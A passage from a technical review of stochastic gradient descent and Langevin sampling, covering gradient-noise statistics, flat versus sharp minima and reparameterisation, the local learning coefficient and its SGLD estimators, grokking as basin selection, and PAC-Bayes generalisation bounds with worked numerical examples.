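Xie and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the gradient values were grouped. Simsekli and colleagues had pooled the values for all the network's weights and treated them as draws from one distribution. Different weights have very different noise levels, and pooling Gaussians of unequal width produces heavy tails. When Xie and colleagues instead compared the noise across minibatches, it looked nearly Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. Smith and Le similarly checked one weight of an untrained network and found that its gradient distribution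 had two peaks across single examples and one slightly skewed peak across batches of 30. These checks support the Gaussian assumption for ordinary batches, but they used small networks, and averages over batches reveal little about rare extremes.

The weights themselves can have heavy tails even if the noise is Gaussian, because minibatches also disagree about the curvature. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, work through a case with one weight, in which each minibatch has its own slope and its own curvature. Let the curvature have mean λ and variance Γ. One step multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − η × curvature), so on average the squared distance changes by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ + η²(λ² + Γ), plus a contribution from the random slope. The cloud stays finite only if this factor is below 1, which requires

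ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ)

The usual continuous approximation requires only ηΓ < 2λ for stability. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10, it predicts that the weights stay near the minimum for any Γ up to 200, but real SGD stays there only up to Γ = 100. At Γ = 150, the variance of the weights grows by half at every step. SGD leaves such a minimum because of this growth, rather than by crossing a barrier at the rate the escape formula assumes.

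Large steps can expel the weights even when minibatches do not differ. If Γ is zero, the condition reduces to λ < 2/η, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the weights cannot stay at a minimum with curvature above 200. This may explain why the one-dimensional simulations in the forum post mentioned earlier showed escapes from a sharp minimum once a parameter that controls sharpness passed about 1.6. At that value, the loss function's curvature is about 210, and the main experiment used a learning rate of 0.01. The escape rate also depended much less on batch size than on learning rate, which fits overshooting better than noise-driven climbing.

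### Where SGD ends up in the long run

Langevin dynamics has a simple long-run distribution, exp(−U/T), but a general counterpart for SGD has been hard to find. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) derives one with large-deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events. It assigns every path an action, which is low if the path follows the downhill gradient and high if the path needs a long series of favorable gradient errors. SGD travels from one minimum to another with probability of about exp(−A/η), where A is the lowest action of any path between them and η is the learning rate. Combining these actions gives each minimum an energy E. In the long run, SGD visits each minimum with a frequency proportional to exp(−E/η), which has the form of a Gibbs distribution with the learning rate as its temperature.

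With Gaussian noise of the same variance σ² in every direction and everywhere, the energy is 2L/σ², so it depends only on the depth of a minimum. Width still affects the frequencies, but its contribution does not grow as η shrinks, so the exponential effect of depth outweighs it at small η. This agrees with the earlier finding that cooling removes the preference for wide modes.

When the noise varies from place to place, SGD may spend most of its time near a minimum that is not the deepest. Suppose a deep basin has a barrier of 0.02 and noise variance 4, and a shallower neighbour has a barrier of 0.01 and noise variance 1. If the noise is constant within each basin, the escape time grows exponentially with twice the barrier divided by the product of the variance and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, this exponent is 10 for the deep basin and 20 for the shallow one, so SGD spends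 about 22,000 times longer in the shallow basin.

Azizian and colleagues also analyze noise that grows with both the loss and the curvature, as earlier experiments had found in neural networks. With this noise, if we compare a minimum with the others, their energies have a lower bound inversely proportional to that minimum's curvature, so a flatter minimum has a larger guaranteed advantage. This supports the dependence on curvature that Xie and colleagues found, and the theory covers discrete steps and non-Gaussian noise.

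However, one of its assumptions, that noise is present in every direction, excludes large networks. The gradients of N training examples vary in at most N − 1 directions, so a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples has at least 950,000 directions without minibatch noise at a given point. Injected noise of any strength would satisfy the assumption, so the theorem fits SGLD better than the SGD in the paper's title.

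### Flat directions

Minibatch noise is weakest where the loss is flat. At a degenerate minimum, where the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue, the noise can disappear along the zero-eigenvalue directions, and SGD then stops moving along them. The forum post demonstrates this on the two-variable loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, whose minima form the line w₁ = 0. The origin is the flattest point on that line, and the posterior concentrates there as data accumulate. SGD runs that reached the line elsewhere stayed where they were, although no barrier separated them from the origin. Replacing w₁⁴ with w₁² gives the loss positive curvature in the w₁ direction along the line, away from the origin. Noise in that direction then keeps pushing the weights off the line, where the gradient moves them towards the origin in a zigzag.

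Corlouer and colleagues note that Langevin dynamics does not slow down in this way, since its injected noise has the same strength everywhere. Two-variable losses are much simpler than real networks, but the mechanism depends only on the link between noise and curvature. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker build a similar idea into a theory of long runs, in which SGD spreads like a fluid through a porous material. They conclude that SGD's steady distribution within a region, if one exists, is the posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for how accessible each set of weights is.

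Ignashin and colleagues find that in real vision and language models, SGD drifts along nearly flat directions, where the noise is weak but not zero. The variance of the weights levels off in sharp directions but keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones. Weights whose variance never stops growing have no long-run distribution, so neither the posterior nor any Gibbs distribution describes SGD in those directions over the length of a normal run.

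The main source of noise in an SGLD run therefore depends on the direction. In one step, minibatch noise adds a variance of about η²a/n along a direction with curvature a, and injected noise adds 2η/N. These are equal when a = 2n/(ηN), which is 0.04 for a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and 50,000 examples. Minibatch noise is larger only above that curvature. Most Hessian eigenvalues in large networks are close to zero, so injected noise causes most of the movement along valleys, while minibatch noise dominates in the few sharp directions. According to Xie and colleagues, the weights escape through these sharp directions.

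Injected noise can also undo the simplifying effect of minibatch noise. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, show that gradient noise draws SGD towards sets of weights that SGD cannot leave, and that these sets correspond to simpler subnetworks. For instance, if all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero and the unit outputs zero for zero input, every minibatch gives those weights a gradient of zero, so they stay at zero. Chen and colleagues credit this collapse with improving generalisation. SGLD leaves such a set at its first step, because the injected noise moves every weight.

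## Can width be measured independently of how a model is parameterised?

Curvature depends on the coordinates used for the weights, and in many neural networks one can change it at will without changing the function the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) therefore argue in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation as they stand.

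### Rescaling a network

Their main argument concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a widely used component that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights into a layer of ReLUs by a positive number a multiplies the layer's output by a. Dividing the next layer's weights by a cancels the change, so the network gives the same output for every input, including inputs that were not in its training data.

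Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model predicts y as w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), the inputs are positive with a mean square of 1, and the right answer is always y = x. For positive weights the mean loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The loss L is zero along the whole curve w₁w₂ = 1. At the point (a, 1/a) on this curve, the Hessian of L has eigenvalues a² + 1/a² and 0. The larger one is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although all three points give the same model.

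Dinh and colleagues prove that this holds for ReLU networks in general. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead, following Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, also fails. In the two-weight model, the strip where w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 gets thinner as w₁ grows, but it never ends and its area is infinite. Every minimum of a ReLU network with non-zero layers is infinitely flat by this measure, so volume cannot be used to rank them.

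Other networks have the same problem under a general change of coordinates, which can make any chosen minimum flatter or sharper than its neighbours. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a claim about flatness means little until someone specifies the parameterisation, though they do not dispute that minima which generalise well in practice tend to be flatter.

### What the evidence preserves

Smith and Le reply that the Bayesian evidence does not have this defect, because it integrates over the weights. The weight in the earlier example has a curvature of 100, a prior precision (the reciprocal of the variance) of 1 and an Occam factor of 0.1. Measuring it in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger. The curvature falls to 1, so the mode looks much flatter, but the prior precision falls to 0.01 and the Occam factor is still 0.1. Rescaling the weight without changing the prior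 to match would define a different model.

Smith and Le note that the quadratic approximation to the evidence does not share this invariance. For a positive weight w with unnormalised posterior w·exp(−w), the exact integral is 1, but the approximation gives 0.92 if the coordinate is w and 0.96 if it is log w. The answers differ because a bell curve fits the density better in log w than in w.

In the two-weight model, a Gaussian prior with precision c adds c(w₁² + w₂²)/2 to U, which is c at (1, 1) and about 50c at (10, 0.1). This weight decay pulls the weights along the curve towards the balanced point, so the rescaled copies are not separate minima of U but parts of one basin with a finite mass. The rescaling objection therefore applies to comparing the curvatures at two chosen points, but not to comparing the masses of basins.

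### Equal noise in which coordinates?

SGLD adds noise of equal strength to every weight in whatever parameterisation the program uses. In the earlier example of two wells with curvatures of 1 and 100, the sampler spends ten times as long in the wide well. If we change the coordinate so that the narrow well is stretched tenfold and the wide one is unchanged, both wells have curvature 1, and SGLD run on the same U spends equal time in each. To recover the original 10 to 1 odds, we must also transform the density, which raises U in the stretched well by log 10, or about 2.3.

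A Bayesian who changes coordinates makes this correction when transforming the prior. Someone who adds noise to an ordinary training run implicitly chooses a prior. If the run uses weight decay, the prior is an independent Gaussian of equal variance on each weight, and otherwise it is a uniform density. In the two-weight model, the uniform density has infinite mass, so the chain has no stationary distribution and can drift along the curve indefinitely. Smith and Le's reply makes the preference for wide modes well defined once the prior is fixed, but it gives no reason to think that regions that are wide in the usual coordinates predict well.

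Even with the correction, the chain's path depends on the coordinates. Noise that adds 0.01 to w₂ changes the product w₁w₂ by 0.01 at (1, 1) and by 0.1 at (10, 0.1).

### Minima with flat directions

At every minimum of the two-weight model, one eigenvalue is zero, so the determinant formula for a basin's mass fails, as it does for large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) replaces the determinant with a number from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same function.

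Let V(δ) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose mean loss exceeds the minimum by less than δ. As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ≈ constant × δ^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Along a direction where the loss rises as the square of the distance, the allowed distance is proportional to √δ, which contributes ½ to λ. A direction where it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. A regular minimum, curved in all d directions, has λ = d/2. The two-weight model has λ = ½, because its low-loss region is a strip whose width shrinks as √δ.

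These contributions add up only when the loss is a sum of separate terms. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = ¼, since the loss is low wherever either weight is small enough. They also interpret λ in terms of description length, which grows by λ bits when a small tolerance δ is halved.

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near the minimum by factors that stay between two positive constants. It can change the constant in front of δ^λ but not the exponent, so λ is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Because λ excludes that constant, it cannot distinguish the two minima in the earlier example with 1,000 weights. Both have λ = 500, although their masses differ by a factor of 5 × 10²⁰.

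The link to the posterior comes from the free energy, minus the logarithm of a basin's mass. The posterior concentrates on weights whose summed loss is within a few units of the minimum, which means a mean loss within about 1/N. The volume of that region is proportional to N^(−λ), so

free energy ≈ NL + λ log N

where L is the mean loss at the minimum. With 50,000 examples, log N is 10.8. A basin whose λ is lower by 10 therefore makes up for a summed loss that is higher by 108, or about 0.002 per example. With 500,000 examples the same difference in λ offsets only 0.0003 per example, so more data again weakens the preference for width.

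*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that squeezes six features into two dimensions, arranging them as the corners of a polygon. It reports λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687 for the five-cornered solution, and λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482 for the six-cornered one. The sixth corner fixes three more parameters, which adds 3/2 to λ. With these values, the formula favours five corners below about 450 examples and six above, though the terms it omits also matter at such small N.

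A solution with a low λ is not necessarily simple in other senses. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w that computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function f₁ has λ = ½, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the model is biased towards the table. They conjecture that real networks behave better than this contrived example.

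### Estimating λ with SGLD

For a sampler at temperature T, each quadratic direction adds T/2 to the average summed loss, as in the two wells. A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power adds T/4, and a flat one adds nothing. Dividing the average rise in NL by T therefore gives λ. Lau and colleagues use

λ̂ = (N/T) × (average of L over the draws − L(θ*)), with T = log N

where θ* is the trained network. They choose this temperature because, by a result of Watanabe's, the average summed loss then matches the free energy to leading order. With 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.01 in the mean loss gives an estimate of about 46.

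The draws must stay near θ*, so a Gaussian penalty of strength γ, centred on θ*, takes the place of the prior. Each step is

θ ← θ − (ε/2)[ĝ/T + γ(θ − θ*)] + η

where ĝ is now the minibatch gradient of NL alone and η is the injected noise, as before. The chain starts at θ* and never has to find another basin, though SGLD's other errors remain.

Lau and colleagues then applied the estimator to ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. This fits the idea that noisier training selects wider regions. But nobody knows the true λ of these networks, and a training setting could raise accuracy and lower λ through separate mechanisms.

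### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the minima of these networks are highly degenerate. Recent work in algebraic geometry gives their λ exactly. Lau and colleagues had already reported good accuracy on such networks with up to 100 million weights, but they compared the estimates with the lowest λ of any solution, which is only a lower bound for the solution being tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead generated solutions whose own λ they could compute.

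They compared five samplers on networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions adjust each weight's step using the recent size of its gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. These were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They also ranked networks by λ more reliably, which matters because most users track changes in λ instead of its absolute value.

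Plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at typical solutions but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, whereas the adaptive versions overestimated it at typical solutions. The typical solutions came only from networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because their exact λ takes a lot of computation to find.

On a small language model, where the correct value is not known, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return a wrong value that looked plausible.

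No theorem explains why local sampling works, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard its success as an open problem. The loss of a deep linear network with k layers is a polynomial of degree 2k, so for two or more layers its gradient grows faster than the convergence proofs allow, as in the θ⁴ example, where the chain diverged.

### How far may the draws wander?

The strength γ of the penalty is part of what the estimator measures. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact answer for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, a direction in which the mean loss has curvature a contributes

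½ × (N/T)a / ((N/T)a + γ)

The table applies this to 50,000 examples at T = log N.

| Curvature a | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Sharp directions contribute about ½ each either way, but the contribution of nearly flat directions depends almost entirely on γ, and large networks have far more nearly flat directions than sharp ones. The penalty also reintroduces the dependence on coordinates. Rescaling a weight so that its curvature rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 leaves λ unchanged but multiplies that weight's contribution at γ = 100 by about 70.

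This may explain a puzzle in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025), where the estimates for polynomials of degree up to 1,000, fitted to 500 points, came out below the expected d/2. High powers of small numbers hardly affect the output. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the loss has almost no curvature in the coefficient of x¹⁰, and the estimator treats that coefficient as free to vary. This is a better explanation than Lakkapragada's suggestion that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials agree, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

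In a large language model there may be no good value of the penalty strength γ. When Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on Pythia-1B with γ at its usual value, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. With a penalty strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the prior. They instead restrict the draws to a region where the predictions stay the same, and separately compute how much of each estimate comes from ordinary curvature.

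The estimate also goes wrong when θ* is not a minimum, because the chain can then find lower losses nearby. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this produces negative estimates, although the true λ cannot be negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, analyses a loss with a constant slope and no curvature. With 50,000 examples and a gradient of length 0.01, the estimate for this loss is about −21 at γ = 100 and −2,100 at γ = 1.

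Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss between draws, which needs no reference loss at θ*. Measuring losses on minibatches inflates that variance, so Cai evaluates each draw several times and subtracts the noise. In small networks trained on MNIST, noise made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance at epoch 40. The corrected measure fell and then rose again during training in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and penalty strength, a pattern that the raw variance hid. The shape of a curve over training can thus be more robust than its height, provided the settings are held fixed.

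### Grokking as a choice between basins

Grokking is when a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted the training data almost perfectly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising basin with lower λ. Both basins have nearly zero training loss, so the term λ log N determines which holds more of the posterior.

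They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The estimate of λ, which uses only training data, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new data climbed. The trace of the Hessian followed the same course until this transition ended. After that, λ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise, so the network was moving into a wider region according to λ but a narrower one according to the trace.

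The case for basin selection rests on the measured decline in λ, since the paper's formulas give it less support. For memorisation, Cullen and colleagues hold the first layer fixed and count only the output weights, which gives a λ of at most about 27,000 for a hidden width of 1,024. Their formula for a typical generalising solution counts both layers and gives about 81,000. The two numbers are therefore not comparable, and comparing them directly would rank the basins in the wrong order. Cullen and colleagues call the second a reference value, because a trained network can have a lower λ if some of its hidden units duplicate others.

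The difference in free energy also predicts little about when grokking happens. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same kind of task, of which 168 grokked, and tested whether the delay depended exponentially on the drop in free energy. The trend was in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation in the delay. A second test, on the toy model with polygons, was inconclusive.

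Networks can also move towards higher λ. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from a few examples in the input, with training data drawn from a fixed set of rules. When that set was of intermediate size, the networks first learned a general method that works for any rule, then abandoned it for a more complex one specialised to the training rules. The specialised method has a lower loss on the training distribution but does not generalise to new rules. Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between complexity and loss, with complexity counting for more early in training and loss for more later.

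## What can be proved about injected noise and generalisation?

Measurements of width yield only correlations with generalisation. Theorists have proved guarantees for training with injected noise, but mostly without using width. They put an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error, by showing that noise restricts how much the final weights can depend on the particular training examples.

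### How noise limits memorisation

A model overfits when its weights fit chance features of the training set. Suppose a training step moves one weight by an amount that varies from dataset to dataset with standard deviation s, and the algorithm then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, the step adds at most ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats of information about the data to that weight (a nat is 1.44 bits). This limit is 0.005 nats when σ is ten times s and 0.35 nats when σ equals s, and it grows without bound as σ approaches zero.

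Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, starts from a standard inequality that turns such limits into a bound on the gap:

|average gap| ≤ √(2R²I/N)

Here I is the information that the final weights carry about the training set, and R measures how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, R is at most ½, so if the weights carry 1,000 nats of information about 50,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.1.

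A proof can also add noise to an imaginary copy of SGD's path, leaving the actual training unchanged. The bound then includes a penalty for how much the loss changes when noise perturbs the final weights. For a quadratic loss, noise of variance s² in every direction raises the loss on average by s²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, so the penalty is smaller at a flat minimum. Width therefore tightens this bound for plain SGD, although it does not appear in most bounds for Langevin training.

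### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of training set. David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomly drawn weights, in the late 1990s. One first chooses a distribution ν over the weights without looking at the data. Training then produces another distribution, ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error under ρ exceeds the average training error by at most

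√((KL(ρ‖ν) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

KL(ρ‖ν) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(ρ/ν) over draws from ρ. It is small if training has barely changed the distribution and large if training has concentrated it in a tiny part of ν. For a single fixed set of weights and a continuous ν it is infinite, so the bound is useless for ordinary training. Noise makes the divergence finite by spreading ρ out.

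Width does appear in this general form, through its logarithm. In the earlier example with an Occam factor of 0.01, where the data narrowed the range of one weight a hundredfold, the divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. With a thousand such weights and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.21. If the final range were twice as wide in every direction, the bound would fall only to 0.20.

The Gibbs distribution minimises a version of this bound. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any β fixed in advance, the average test loss under ρ is at most

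E[L] + KL(ρ‖ν)/β + β/(8N) + ln(1/δ)/β

where E[L] is the average training loss under ρ. Only the first two terms depend on ρ. Let G be the Gibbs distribution proportional to exp(−βL)ν, and let Z be its normalising constant. Expanding the logarithm in KL(ρ‖G) gives

β E[L] + KL(ρ‖ν) = KL(ρ‖G) − ln Z

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the left side is smallest when ρ = G. A sampler that reaches G therefore achieves the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to ν. The guarantee can still be weak, because at β = N the term β/(8N) adds 0.125 however much data there is.

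### Bounds that follow the training path

A sampler that has not converged needs a separate argument, because its distribution is not yet G. One approach uses stability, the idea that a model generalises if replacing one training example hardly changes it. Another, the entropy flow method, tracks the divergence from ν over time. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, summarise it as

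d KL/dt ≤ B − γ KL

Gradients from the data drive the weights away from ν, which gives the term B, while the noise and regularisation pull their distribution back towards ν, which gives the term γ KL. The divergence levels off at about B/γ, so the bound need not grow with training time.

Mou and colleagues (2018) proved two generalisation bounds for SGLD. The one based on stability grows with training time. The one based on PAC-Bayes instead depends on the size of the gradients along the path, which usually grows with the number of weights. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) proved a bound that does not grow with time, but it grows exponentially with β and its constants depend on the number of weights. Futami and Fujisawa (2023) improved on it, though their bound still depends on the gradients. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in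 Langevin Dynamics* that this bound also contains the factor e^(8βC), where C is an upper limit on the loss.

With 50,000 examples, β = N and C = 1, the exponential factor has more than 170,000 digits. Keeping it below 100 would require β below 0.6, and at that temperature the data hardly influence the weights. Exponential factors like this typically come from convergence rates, which become very small at low temperatures. The same problem weakens Raginsky and colleagues' result. None of these bounds includes the width of a minimum.

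### The second-law argument

Harel and colleagues avoid the convergence rate altogether. In their setting, the weights start as a draw from a Gaussian ν with variance 1/c in every direction and then follow

dθ = −∇L dt − (c/β)θ dt + √(2/β) dW

The long-run distribution is G, proportional to exp(−βL)ν. The temperature applies to the data and not to the prior, and at β = N the distribution is the ordinary posterior. Let pₜ be the distribution of the weights at time t, and let E₀[L] and Eₜ[L] be the average training loss at the start and at time t. The proof then has five steps:

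1. The divergence KL(pₜ‖G) never increases. Applying the same random moves to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, and these moves leave G unchanged. Thomas Cover described this as a generalised second law of thermodynamics.
2. Since ln(G/ν) = −βL − ln Z, the divergence from the start is KL(pₜ‖ν) = KL(pₜ‖G) − β Eₜ[L] − ln Z.
3. At time zero the weights have distribution ν, so KL(p₀‖G) = β E₀[L] + ln Z.
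4. By step 1, the value in step 3 is an upper limit on KL(pₜ‖G). Substituting it into step 2 cancels ln Z and leaves KL(pₜ‖ν) ≤ β(E₀[L] − Eₜ[L]).
5. The loss is never negative, so KL(pₜ‖ν) ≤ β E₀[L]. Inserting this into the PAC-Bayes bound completes the proof.

The cancellation in step 4 removes Z, an integral over every possible setting of the weights that nobody can compute. The remaining inequality limits how far the distribution of the weights can move from its starting point, in proportion to the fall in loss, with β setting the ratio.

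With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the average gap at any time t is therefore at most

√((β E₀[L] + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

The gap is measured for an error between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of wrong answers, while the training loss L can be different. For the outcome of a single run, the largest possible starting loss replaces the average one, and that maximum can depend on the number of weights if the loss is unbounded.

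The bound does not depend on the number of weights, the training time or any property of the landscape, so it holds equally for a chain that has mixed and one stuck in a narrow basin. Any generalisation benefit the theorem establishes for injected noise therefore does not depend on a preference for wide modes.

### How strong is the bound?

An untrained two-class network has a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69. The table applies the bound to that starting loss and omits the ln(1/δ) term, which is negligible for large datasets. The last column uses a tighter PAC-Bayes inequality that Harel and colleagues also give. With zero training error and this starting loss, that inequality limits test error to about 1 − 2^(−β/N).

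| β | Temperature N/β | Largest gap | Largest test error if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01N | 100 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 0.1N | 10 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.4N | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| N | 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 2N | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With two equally common labels, guessing gives an error of 0.5, so the bound of 0.59 at β = N is vacuous. The bound falls below 0.5 only when β is less than 0.72N, that is, at temperatures somewhat above that of the true posterior. At β = 0.4N it is 0.37, which is useful but loose.

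The bound fails at β = N because the weights can store one bit per example, which is exactly what memorising N binary labels requires. At this β, the theorem allows a divergence of up to N ln 2, so the weights can concentrate on a fraction 2^(−N) of the starting distribution, which gives them enough precision to store those bits. At β = 0.4N, they can store at most 0.4 bits per example.

### What the theorem assumes

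The bound requires the weight decay to match the initialisation, because the proof compares both the initial and the long-run distributions with the same ν. Harel and colleagues construct a chain that overfits at intermediate times, even though its initial and final distributions do not depend on the data.

A mismatch between the starting variance and the matching value increases the divergence by an amount that grows with the number of weights. For a million weights, a starting variance 10 per cent above the matching value adds about 2,300 to the divergence. With 50,000 examples, this raises the bound at β = 0.4N from 0.37 to 0.40. A starting variance twice the matching value adds about 153,000 and raises the bound to 1.29. Harel and colleagues point out that if the mismatch is confined to one layer, only that layer's weights add to the divergence.

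They argue that weight decay cannot explain the generalisation by itself, because networks with roughly as many weights as examples can fit arbitrary labels even when their weights stay within the range of a standard initialisation. Some restriction on the weights is still necessary for a bound that holds however long training runs. Without such a restriction, a flexible enough network trained on random labels would probably reach high training accuracy at some point, and no model can generalise from random labels.

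The theorem also assumes continuous time, exact gradients and noise of equal strength in every direction. SGLD's long-run distribution is generally unknown, and correcting it would take a Metropolis test on the full dataset. Dupuis and colleagues similarly object that many algorithms may have no suitable long-run distribution, or one that nobody can write down. Their bounds cover SGD and SGLD by letting the algorithm run for a random number of steps, and depend on how much each step differs from one that ignores the data.

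Noise whose strength changes with the loss is easier to handle. Harel and colleagues derive the long-run distribution for noise with variance proportional to L + a, where a is a small constant. This resembles minibatch noise, which fades as the model fits its data. With a = 0.01 and a starting loss of ln 2, the starting-loss term in the bound is about 4.2, compared with 69 for noise held at the low final level. The noise at the start of training therefore does much to keep the bound small. The calculation still requires equal noise in all directions, which minibatch noise does not have.

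### What noise costs in training error

A small gap does not imply a low test error. As β approaches zero, the distribution of the weights approaches ν regardless of the data, so the gap disappears but the model's predictions are no better than guesses. Harel and colleagues stress that their theorem does not imply that more noise improves test error, since noise can raise the training error by more than it shrinks the gap. They do think noise can make training error more trustworthy, because it keeps training error high on data that no model could learn, so a low training error is no longer the result of memorisation.

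The trade-off can be calculated exactly in linear regression with d weights, where noise raises the average training loss by about d/(2β). Suppose there are 100 weights, N = 50,000 examples, label noise of variance 1, and β = 2,000. The unavoidable loss is about 0.5 and the injected noise adds 0.025 to both training and test loss, while the bound for an error between 0 and 1 is about 0.17. Noise is nearly harmless here because β can be much larger than d and much smaller than N. By this count, no such β exists for networks with more weights than examples, though many of their weights may hardly affect the loss.

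Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, bound the training loss of neural networks in the same setting as Harel and colleagues. They use the second law to show that events that are very unlikely at initialisation remain unlikely throughout training. At initialisation, a sufficiently large network can almost certainly reduce its error on every example by gradient descent, so this remains true during training even if the weights move far from their initial values. The average training loss then falls exponentially towards a floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature.

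For a network with one hidden layer and standard scaling, the floor is proportional to N/β, plus a term that becomes negligible if the layer is large enough. For deeper networks, the guaranteed floor is proportional to N²/β. The theorem covers networks with smooth activation functions, trained with squared loss on well-separated inputs. It also requires roughly βN units in each layer, which means billions of units per layer when β = N = 50,000. In this paper, "width" means the number of units in a layer, and the result does not involve the width of a minimum.

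The bounds guarantee a small gap only when β is well below N, and a low training loss only when β is well above N. Tsipory and colleagues explain why nobody can remove this conflict without assumptions about the labels. If β grew more slowly than N, for example as N^0.99, the gap would vanish as the dataset grew, even for random labels. A theorem that guaranteed low training loss for the same β would then imply that networks can predict random labels. The paper's experiments used β between 10N and 100N, where the training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β. The gap bound is vacuous throughout this range unless the starting loss is very small.

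### Width at low temperatures

Real networks often generalise at temperatures where the bounds above fail. Any theory of generalisation at these temperatures must depend on the data, because the same network can memorise random labels at the same temperature. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proves a data-dependent bound in which width does appear.

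Let φ(s) be the fraction of the prior ν whose training loss is at most s, with losses between 0 and 1. If a draw θ from the Gibbs distribution has almost no training loss, its test loss is at most about Λ/N, apart from a small logarithmic term, where

Λ = the smallest value, over all r, of βr + ln(1/φ(L(θ) + r))

Raising the allowed loss r slightly includes more of the prior, which lowers the second term but increases βr. If r is 1, every setting of the weights is included and Λ is at most β, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the data, like those for high temperatures. At low temperatures a small r is better, and Λ then depends on the volume of weights with low loss.

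The earlier volume formula connects Λ to the local learning coefficient λ. If φ(s) is a constant times s^λ, then for a typical draw Λ is about λ ln(β/λ), plus a term for the constant. Without that term, Λ is about 620 when λ = 100 and β = N = 50,000, which limits the test loss to roughly 0.012. The omitted term may be large, so this is a best case, but it shows how a lower λ could give a stronger guarantee.

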